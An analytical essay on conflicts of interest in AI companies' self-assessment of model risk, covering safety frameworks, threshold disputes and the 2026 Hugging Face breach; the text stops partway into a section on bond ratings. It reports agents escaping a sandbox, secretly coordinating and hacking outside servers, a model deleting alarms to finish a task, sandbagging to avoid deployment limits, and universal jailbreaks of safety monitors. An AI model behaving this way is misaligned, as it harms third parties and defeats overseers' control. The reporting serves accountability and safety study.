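# Conflicts of interest when AI companies assess the risks of their own products

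## Who decides whether a new AI model is safe enough to release

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Before such a company releases a new model, its own staff test whether the model could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. Its own managers then decide whether the results are good enough, even though the company stands to earn money from the release.

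Governments usually play only a small part in the decision to release a model. California can penalise a developer that breaks its own published safety policy, but the developer writes the policy and judges its models against it. Officials can also intervene after a launch. Anthropic itself decided to release its model Fable 5, for example. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) records that in June 2026, within days of the public release, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend the model, citing national security.

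### What a conflict of interest is

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson distinguished primary from secondary interests in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993). A primary interest is what a professional's judgement is supposed to serve, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. A secondary interest is something else the professional stands to gain, typically money. A conflict exists in conditions where judgement about the primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced" by the secondary one (quoted in Spevick, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, 2003).

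In 2009, a committee of the US Institute of Medicine revised Thompson's definition in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*. Thompson had written of a tendency, while the committee wrote of circumstances that create a risk. The change matters because the risk exists whether or not anybody gives in to it. Saying that someone has a conflict of interest therefore describes their position and does not accuse them of dishonesty. The secondary interest may be respectable, such as wanting to be paid. Rodwin points out in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine* that the concept has long had a clear and agreed meaning in law and public policy, so it is not a new idea from critics of industry.

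People who are told they have a conflict of interest tend to answer "look at my record" or "judge the decision, not my finances". The committee responded to the first that outsiders can rarely establish a person's motives, and that the motives behind an institution's decisions are even harder to establish. It responded to the second that most people affected by a decision lack the knowledge to judge it, and those who have the knowledge may only be able to judge it after the damage is done. Both points apply to AI. A member of the public cannot rerun a developer's weapons tests, and an expert who could may never get access to the unreleased model.

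The definition needs adapting to fit a company. Doctors take on a duty to patients as part of the job, but the managers of an ordinary company answer to its shareholders, so a duty to put public safety first has to come from somewhere else. At OpenAI, it comes from one of the written conditions on which the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the company to restructure in 2025. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring, explains that directors must consider only the company's mission of benefiting humanity when they decide on safety and security. Other developers' duty to the public rests more on their own promises.

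Developers' stronger reply is that holding back a model can also harm the public. OpenAI (2026) argues that security teams need highly capable models to find weaknesses before attackers do. If that is right, a release decision sets one public good against another. The Institute of Medicine's committee would call this a conflict of obligation, in which two primary interests compete and neither automatically takes priority. The argument is a serious one in cybersecurity, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because the company weighing the two goods makes money from releasing the model.

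### From training to release

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have each published a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A capability threshold is the level of a capability at which the company must add stronger safeguards or stop. OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework and names its thresholds High and Critical. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was preparing for release in August and September 2026, is a useful example because it reached Critical, the higher threshold.

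OpenAI's staff first train and test a model in sandboxes, computing environments sealed off from the outside world. Employees then use it for practical work, and finally the company releases it to customers. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes a safety review before each move to the next stage. Astra went through an earlier, looser version of this review process.

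OpenAI's staff also run the tests for dangerous capabilities. They try to draw out the most a model can do, which is called elicitation. When testing cyberattack skills, they switch off the filters that would block such requests from a customer. Accounts differ on which staff do this work. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. Outside testers help with some models. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it gives them early versions and offers all of them payment, which some decline, and that payment never depends on the result.

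Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own senior people, then compares the results with the threshold. In August OpenAI thought Astra might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and by 1 September, after more tests, it had concluded that Astra was. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines Critical as the ability, with the right tools and access, to find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

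OpenAI's framework had never specified what safeguards a Critical model would need, though OpenAI had promised to write them before any model reached that level. In August it announced that it would revise the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but it classified Astra as Critical before publishing the revision. The group Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI was improvising safeguards when it already needed them, which seems fair given the sequence of events. The group also credits OpenAI for slowing its training while it worked the safeguards out.

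OpenAI's leadership approves releases and can overrule the Safety Advisory Group. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, wants OpenAI to abolish the power to overrule the group. The Safety and Security Committee ranks above the leadership and can require further precautions or halt a release. It is made up of part-time members of the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent. The institute's reviewers could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, can stop a deployment against the wishes of executives, and they found no procedure at xAI connecting a crossed threshold to the decision to deploy. Several frameworks also make a company's restraint depend on what its competitors do.

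The developer also writes the system card, which it publishes with the model to report the safety tests and its conclusions from them (Google and some others call this a "model card"). OpenAI's cards include summaries of what outside testers found. After release, the developer monitors how the model behaves in use. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, by late October OpenAI's monitoring covered every evaluation and every reinforcement-learning run (a kind of training by trial and reward) for models at least as capable as Astra, along with some external deployments.

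OpenAI employs nearly all the people who test the model, classify it, choose its safeguards, approve it and write the public report. The outside testers have contracts with OpenAI. Only the board committee is somewhat independent, but all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board.

The process does not always end in approval. OpenAI put its own model in the highest risk category, Critical, which brought extra work and delay. It later held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, and paused the training of its most advanced models for 11 days. These were real sacrifices, but a sceptic would add that a Critical rating also shows customers how powerful the product is, and that OpenAI held back the model and paused training only after a public accident.

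### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, with their usual restraints reduced. The test ran many agents, copies of a model that carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages on an improvised message board, and some escaped the sandbox and reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to Not For Private Gain. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July and found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all seemingly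 connected with such tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An OpenAI team had seen agents using the message board in May, and on 27 June an alert led on-call staff to the same activity, but they let the test continue. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible, and it later asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the events of 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported.

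Accounts differ on who noticed first. OpenAI wrote in July that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. Not For Private Gain says the company took a week to realise its models were behind the attack, and realised only after Hugging Face had gone public. Both could be true if OpenAI's staff saw the activity without connecting it to Hugging Face.

Nobody at OpenAI had approved the prototype for release, and the company says it never intended to release it. The important decisions were smaller and came earlier. Employees chose to let a test continue, and then to resume testing three days after agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. A framework that focuses on the moment of release can miss such decisions.

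### Who gains and who loses

An early release brings in subscriptions and fees from businesses that build on the model, and those businesses are reluctant to rebuild their products around a competitor's. It also impresses investors, which matters to OpenAI, for example, because it is reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. Employees who own shares also stand to gain. A late release delays these benefits while the company keeps paying for staff and computing, and a rival may win the customers in the meantime.

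Safety precautions use resources even when they cause no delay. Constantin put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent of computing power. OpenAI acknowledged in July that its tighter controls came "at the cost of research velocity", and in November that its stricter requirements slow releases.

An accident also exposes the company to financial losses and limits on what it can do. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, which he called the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. OpenAI's spokesman said the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. At least eight other states were already suing over harm they attribute to ChatGPT, according to the Associated Press' *California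 Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on California's claims.

California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. If a court treated 80 such episodes as one violation each by the two named defendants, the fines would total $400,000, which is tiny compared with the nonprofit's stake in OpenAI, alone worth close to $200 billion. A court could count violations in other ways and reach a much larger sum. The state also wants the company to hand over profits and change its practices, which might hurt it much more than the fines.

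Other losses fall on people who had no say. Hugging Face took no part in OpenAI's decision to keep the test running, but it had to contain the intrusion and reconstruct what had happened. The agents also got into the environment of a customer of Modal Labs, another technology company, and used other people's accounts on outside services. California further alleges that OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites. Economists call this kind of loss an externality. Those who cause it do not bear it, so they have too little reason to prevent it.

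OpenAI, for example, has admitted that the monitors it uses to read its models' written reasoning were not running on the tests in question. It has since tried its upgraded system on a simulation of the incident and reports that the first alarm could have come more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. If that estimate, which the company made with hindsight, is roughly right, the safeguard would have used OpenAI's computing power and spared Hugging Face a break-in. Lawsuits can shift some of the loss back to the company that caused it, but they are slow and depend on someone tracing the harm. They also stop working when the damage exceeds everything the company owns, and safety frameworks are meant to prevent accidents of that kind.

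### The position of the large technology companies

Models are the main product of OpenAI and Anthropic. Google and Microsoft also put models into search, email and office software that people already use, so delaying a model can hold up several other products, whose managers have their own targets. An accident can also affect a very large number of users who never sought out a new AI model.

These companies also sell computing power to the developers they compete with. In October 2025 OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and in the same month Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million of Google's AI chips. They own parts of those developers too. Microsoft said that October that it owned roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI, and a month later it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Amazon had by then invested $8 billion in Anthropic,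 and court filings from earlier in 2025 showed that Google owned about 14 per cent of it. These percentages change with each new round of investment, so they show only the general pattern.

Investing in several AI developers could help or harm safety. An investor with stakes in several developers loses less when one of them falls behind, and has some reason to fear an accident that would damage them all, so it can be more patient about releases. On the other hand, Google rents Anthropic the chips it uses to train and run its models, and gains as a shareholder when those models sell. If Anthropic delayed a model for safety reasons, Google would lose a little from both sources, though it might pick up some of the customers.

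## Where judgement enters a company's assessment of its own model

A company can reach a favourable verdict on its own model without falsifying anything. Between training and release, its staff make many choices, most of which have more than one defensible answer. Staff who want the model to pass can pick the convenient answer each time, often without noticing. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, illustrates nearly every step, because OpenAI published a long account of its tests and critics then accused the company of breaking its own rules.

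### Which risks to test

Testers rarely find a danger they aren't looking for. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a risk closely only if it meets five conditions. There must be a plausible route to the harm and a way to measure the capability behind it. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. People must not already be able to cause it with older tools, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. The three categories that qualify are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research.

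Each condition is reasonable, and each makes the list shorter. In April 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to a separate list of risks it is still studying, saying that nobody can fully study them outside classified settings. It also dropped persuasion from the framework, arguing that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm and that the company could address the problem by banning the use of its products for political campaigning and by investigating misuse. That is a fair reading of the definition, since it is hard to trace thousands of deaths to a persuasive chatbot. But a persuasive chatbot may well be popular, and dropping the category freed the company from measuring each new model against a persuasion threshold before release.

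The subject returned a year later in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, which lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four risks. OpenAI has set no levels for it and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The same document defines an incident as catastrophic if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The financial threshold in OpenAI's voluntary framework is more than a hundred times higher, so the choice of definition alone can decide whether anyone has to test for a risk.

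Some companies leave out risks that their rivals test for. The Future of Life Institute found no data from xAI on whether its models can do AI research.

### How hard to push the model

A test score reflects the effort of the testers as well as the ability of the model. It depends on the tools they give the model, how long they let it work and whether they stop it from refusing. A team hoping for a low score can stop improving its set-up once the score is comfortably under the threshold. If the score is alarmingly high, the same team will probably check for mistakes. Both habits look sensible, but together they push the results down.

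To avoid underestimating its models, OpenAI commits to testing them with the strongest settings, a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and the best available scaffolding, meaning the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. It treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) adds that the company counts refusals as successes when it compares a model with a threshold, so a model cannot appear less capable by declining to answer a question about weapons.

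Testers have to decide when to stop. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that had early access to GPT-5.3-Codex, found that the model was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours and more than 50 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. A tester who stopped after one hour would have accurately reported a weaker performance. Results also depend on how much help testers give the model. In one task built by OpenAI's staff, the model must reverse-engineer an unfamiliar program and attack the server running it. Earlier models solved it only when staff supplied the memory addresses they needed, but GPT-5.3-Codex solved it without that help.

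A model can also lower its own score by deliberately underperforming, which is called sandbagging. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes underperformed on questions about biology or chemistry. In some cases its written reasoning referred to avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Under its framework, OpenAI must either overcome sandbagging or assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's real ability, which someone at the company has to choose.

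### How many times to run a test

Language models don't behave the same way every time, so testers repeat their tests. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1 per cent of runs. A team that has the resources for only 100 independent runs has about a 37 per cent chance (0.99^100) of never seeing the behaviour, and could then truthfully report that it didn't. It would need about 300 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. With 500 runs, the chance of missing it falls to about 0.7 per cent.

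The number of test runs affects what a company finds. If a behaviour occurs in about 3 per cent of runs, a test of 100 runs will miss it roughly one time in twenty, so a clean result does not rule out a rate that high. Over a million customer runs, even a 1 per cent rate would produce about 10,000 occurrences.

OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex 16 attempts at each simulated network attack and recorded a pass if at least one succeeded. A model that succeeds at an attack one time in twenty would fail all 16 attempts about 44 per cent of the time (0.95^16), whereas a real attacker could keep trying for as long as they liked.

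The scoring rule also affects the result. For a set of hacking puzzles, OpenAI counted whether the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts. For CVE-Bench, a test of finding and exploiting flaws in web applications, it used the average success rate of single attempts. A task that a model solves one time in five scores about 93 per cent under the first rule and 20 per cent under the second. OpenAI uses the average to measure consistency, on the sensible grounds that an attacker whose attempts often fail is easier to detect.

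But small differences can then matter a lot. OpenAI says that its previous coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, stayed below the High threshold for cybersecurity because it wasn't consistent enough, which OpenAI tests with CVE-Bench. The older model scored 87 per cent on it and the newer one 90 per cent. Technical problems limited OpenAI to 34 of the 40 challenges, and it ran each three times, for a total of 102 attempts. The difference of three percentage points is about three attempts, which chance could easily produce. The newer model also did far better on the simulated networks, completing 80 per cent of the scenarios compared with 53 per cent for the older one, so its classification didn't depend on those three attempts. The older model's classification may have come close to depending on them. OpenAI treats success on all three of its cybersecurity tests as necessary for a High rating, so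 falling short on any one of them keeps a model below the threshold.

### How to read an ambiguous threshold

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, accused OpenAI of releasing it without safeguards against misalignment that a High rating required. A misaligned model works against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. OpenAI replied that the group had misread its safety framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It said it had meant to require these safeguards only if a High model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability.

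The disputed passage is a table in OpenAI's framework that describes each risk in one column and lists the safeguards in the next. For High cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment". The condition about autonomy appears only in the risk column, so the Midas Project's reading is the more natural one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, gave the same interpretation before the dispute arose, but qualified it with "probably".

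OpenAI's reading has some support elsewhere in the document. In a second table, OpenAI calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model with long-range autonomy reaches High in any category. For cybersecurity, that rule would be redundant if reaching High were enough by itself to require the report. OpenAI also lists a lack of autonomy among the arguments its staff may use to show that a misaligned model could do no harm. But staff would make that argument inside a safeguards report, which the Safety Advisory Group would then examine, so it is harder to see it as a reason to skip the report. OpenAI admits in the system card that its monitoring of internal use of the model would not have been adequate for such a report.

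Even if OpenAI's reading is right, the company applied a more cautious standard to cybersecurity than to autonomy. It rated the model High for cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out. For autonomy, it had no robust test, so it relied on substitutes such as a public test of work at a computer terminal, and concluded that it had no evidence of the ability. Elsewhere in the same card, its staff describe results "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". If OpenAI had asked whether it could rule out long-range autonomy, it might well have had to answer no, in which case the safeguards would have applied under its own interpretation.

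OpenAI's spokesperson told Nolan that the model had gone through the full review and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the finding on autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor changed it before the release. This seems the fairest criticism. Companies will always find badly drafted sentences in their policies, but OpenAI published its clarification with the model, after it had already adopted the reading that suited it.

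Fortune (2026) reported that after the Hugging Face breach, experts again questioned whether OpenAI had put these safeguards in place. The breach shows that misbehaviour during internal use, the risk those safeguards address, became a practical problem within five months. It involved other models, so it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex was unsafe.

Stating a limit as a number reduces the room for interpretation but doesn't eliminate it. xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the Midas Project's findings, reports that xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, a week after publishing the rule. The model scored 71.9 per cent, and xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher also reports that xAI later released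 Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 per cent, just inside the limit. Nothing shows that xAI adjusted that model to pass, but a published pass mark gives staff a target.

The best evidence that these pressures reach the people making the decisions comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety framework. A finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors carried on. Gallagher quotes Karnofsky as saying that this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky adds that he doesn't think the pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable calls. He was explaining why Anthropic had given up its binding commitments, so he had a reason to stress the pressure, though no obvious reason to invent it.

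### Which safeguards are enough

OpenAI may release a model rated High once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The phrase sets no numerical threshold, so the company decides what is sufficient after seeing how the safeguards perform.

For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had people attack the automated monitor meant to block dangerous requests and answers. They spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that defeat a safeguard across a whole range of requests, and found six complete and 14 partial ones. In a second exercise, attackers found 132 cases in which the monitor failed to block something it should have. OpenAI decided that the jailbreaks were "not blocking", meaning that they need not delay the release, and promised to fix them.

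The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, then built a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. Given up to 200 tries per request, it worked on about 78 per cent of a set of forbidden requests that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI's first reason for accepting the remaining risk was that new jailbreaks would be challenging to discover, but ten hours is not much of an obstacle for a skilled attacker. OpenAI's other reasons are stronger. The monitor is only one layer of protection, and OpenAI can still detect and ban people who get past it. But the company published no figure for how much these other layers reduce the risk, so outsiders cannot tell whether "sufficiently" was justified.

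A similar problem arose with a later model, GPT-5.5. The institute found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the weakness and that outside attackers working for the company had confirmed the final version blocked every verified severe jailbreak. But the institute was unable to verify that version properly, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The fix may have worked, but the public had to rely on OpenAI's own account of it.

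OpenAI's 2025 framework required the company to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and let the company decide when it had done so.

### What to publish, and when

A company can publish an accurate report that comes too late to be useful or covers an older model. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its safety framework to carry out a new evaluation when an update materially improves performance. Asked whether Google had published one, a spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations covered it. The spokesperson later said that Google had run further evaluations and was satisfied that the release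 was safe.

Google brought out Gemini 3.1 Pro the following week and published a separate model card for it. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model, so the public had used it for seven days without a published assessment. Google hasn't confirmed this, and the inference could be wrong. But more than doubling a score looks like a material improvement whichever model Deep Think used, and Google could avoid publishing anything new by describing the product as a mode of an existing model.

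Where a company puts information also matters. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to the GPT-5.3-Codex card that the High rating activated "the associated safeguards", and explained only much later that it did not think the misalignment safeguards applied. Both statements are defensible, but a journalist on launch day might easily have read just the first.

The question of when to disclose is more pressing after an accident. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies have often disclosed escapes by their agents weeks or months afterwards, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. Waiting can be justified, because investigators need time to establish what happened and publishing a security flaw before it is fixed helps attackers. But these reasons can also give a company that is about to launch a product a convenient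 excuse for delay. In September 2026 OpenAI published rules for disclosing such incidents and promised to lean towards openness even when it was unsure how much an incident mattered.

### How outside reviewers grade the testing

The most systematic comparison of the companies' work is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, whose Summer 2026 edition covers nine developers. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, using published documents and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts graded each company from A to F in each area against absolute standards and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual grades confidential.

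Six of the indicators concern risk assessment. They cover tests for dangerous capabilities, how well those tests draw out a model's abilities, trials of how much a model helps people do harm, independent review of the company's evaluations, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report weaknesses. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received C+, with OpenAI slightly ahead because its tests were broader and its outside testing was more varied. Meta received D+ and xAI D-. The other four, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, failed.

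The institute has its own interest in the grades, because it campaigns for stricter control of AI and poor grades help its case. Elsewhere, the index gives companies credit for answering the institute's questionnaire and for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. One of the seven graders, Sneha Revanur, is president of Encode, the group whose general counsel criticised OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. None of this shows that the grades are wrong. The panel also included academics such as Stuart Russell, and its ranking is easy to defend from the companies' publications.

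A more important limitation is that the graders could judge only what companies had published or told the institute. A company that tested thoroughly but disclosed little would score badly, and good documents might earn a high grade for a company with careless staff. Evidence collection also ended a month before the Hugging Face breach, so OpenAI's first place for risk assessment did not account for its staff later letting a dangerous test continue after warnings.

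### The case for self-assessment

The people who built a model know it better than anyone else, and they can test it in ways that outsiders can't. One of OpenAI's tests for AI research ability consists of 20 problems from its engineering work, each of which had delayed a major project by at least a day. No outsider could have written that test, and outsiders can't easily check it because the answers depend on OpenAI's private code and records.

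Close access also helps staff interpret strange results. During one simulated attack, GPT-5.3-Codex set off so many alarms that it was shut out. It then found a key accidentally left in a log, used it to delete the alarms, and finished the task. OpenAI's staff worked out what had happened, repaired the flaw and described the episode in the system card. An outside tester who saw only the final score would have recorded a simple success.

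Another argument is that the technology changes too quickly for officials to write detailed tests. The policy analyst Dean Ball considers it an advantage that California's law doesn't prescribe any. Even Gallagher, who thinks companies have abused their freedom, agrees that policymakers probably shouldn't write the technical standards. She would give the job to an expert body under government supervision, as the United States does with accounting rules.

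The companies can also point to results that embarrassed them. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High without definitive proof that the model warranted it, and reported how many jailbreaks its attackers had found. In August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, one day after reaching that conclusion (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI itself supplied California's figure of more than 80 losses of control.

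Some alarming disclosures also serve as advertising. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested this about Mythos, a powerful hacking model that Anthropic withheld from the public. Transformer quotes him calling it "clearly incredible marketing" to announce that you have built a bomb and then sell people the shelter. The same suspicion applies to his own company's announcements about Astra, but marketing doesn't explain why OpenAI would disclose that attackers had found six universal jailbreaks for its monitor, or admit that it had no robust test for autonomy. Those admissions are good evidence that OpenAI's testers reported candidly on that model, though they don't show what a company has left out of its other reports.

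On balance, these arguments strongly support having companies run the tests, but they offer much weaker support for letting a company interpret its own thresholds. Knowing how GPT-5.3-Codex works gives OpenAI no special insight into what a sentence in a published policy means, and an outsider with the same test results could have interpreted it equally well.

### What the law demands

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm O'Melveny. These larger companies must write a safety framework, publish it on their websites, implement it and comply with it, according to another firm, Morrison Foerster (2025). The act also forbids misleading statements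 about compliance and protects employees who report dangers. The attorney general enforces it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

A broken promise can therefore be a breach of the law, which is why the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex mattered. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Nolan that a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because the act lets a company choose and change its own plan, and requires only that it follow the plan and be honest about it. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

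Companies have since narrowed what the law can hold them to. Shortly before the California act took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for that purpose, separate from its more detailed voluntary policy. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI similarly named its new Frontier Governance Framework as its official framework under the act, and said its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

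The difference matters for disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. The cybersecurity levels in OpenAI's legal framework repeat much of the wording of High and Critical from the Preparedness Framework, but omit the list of safeguards for each level. OpenAI instead promises to apply "appropriate" measures and not to deploy a model while the remaining risk is above an acceptable level. A critic could no longer cite a sentence in the official framework that requires protection against misalignment at a particular level. They would have to argue that OpenAI's measures were inappropriate, which is far harder to prove.

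One good reason for keeping two documents is that companies would make fewer ambitious promises, and would hesitate to update their policies as they learned more, if breaking any promise carried a legal penalty. But the detailed promises remain as voluntary as they were before the act, and the public may not realise which document is binding.

The California Attorney General's Office's lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach relies instead on older and broader laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI responds that since the breach it has published detailed technical and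 independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. If the unfair-practices claim goes to trial, a court will have to compare what OpenAI told the public about its testing with what its staff did, and OpenAI won't be able to settle the matter by clarifying its own framework.

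## Evidence from other industries on assessors who depend on the assessed

Nobody appears to have measured how much a frontier developer's wish to release a model sways its judgement of the risks. Only a few such companies exist, and outsiders can rarely repeat their tests. But in other industries, assessors have depended for decades on the businesses they assess, and researchers have sometimes checked the assessors' reports against the truth, or looked at whether the reports changed when somebody else began to pay for them.

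### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 its High Court has required annual audits of plants with a high potential to pollute. The plant chooses the auditor and pays the fee. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's water and air, and sends the results to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, the court barred audit firms from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to strike off firms that file false reports.

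These protections didn't achieve much. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report that regulators, auditors and plants all considered the audits unreliable. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At the lower price, some auditors were probably skipping measurements altogether.

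Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly picked about half of the 473 eligible plants in two regions for a new system that ran for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor by lottery and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied the auditors' pay to their accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the engineers' received 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

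The engineers also made surprise visits to plants that had stayed on the old system. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of those plants met the limit for particles in the air, but the engineers found 59 per cent of them over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings, but only 19 per cent of the engineers', fell in a narrow band just under the limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

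The new system cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported violations more often at the plants where the new rules applied. Comparing those firms' readings directly with the engineers' gives a less certain estimate, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight. The estimate is still in the same direction, and it suggests that screening out a few dishonest firms would not have solved Gujarat's problem.

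Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings varied). Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator, which seldom took severe action against plants slightly over a limit but threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70 per cent of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit. A few extremely dirty plants on the old system also inflate the average reduction, which drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the most extreme readings are capped.

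The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show which of them were responsible for the results. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but the researchers didn't randomise the pay separately. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries, and that the engineers might have begun to collude with the auditors over a longer period.

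### Bond ratings after 1974

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Investors used to pay for ratings, but in the early 1970s the two main American agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's switched first, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. For about four years, the two agencies rated the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

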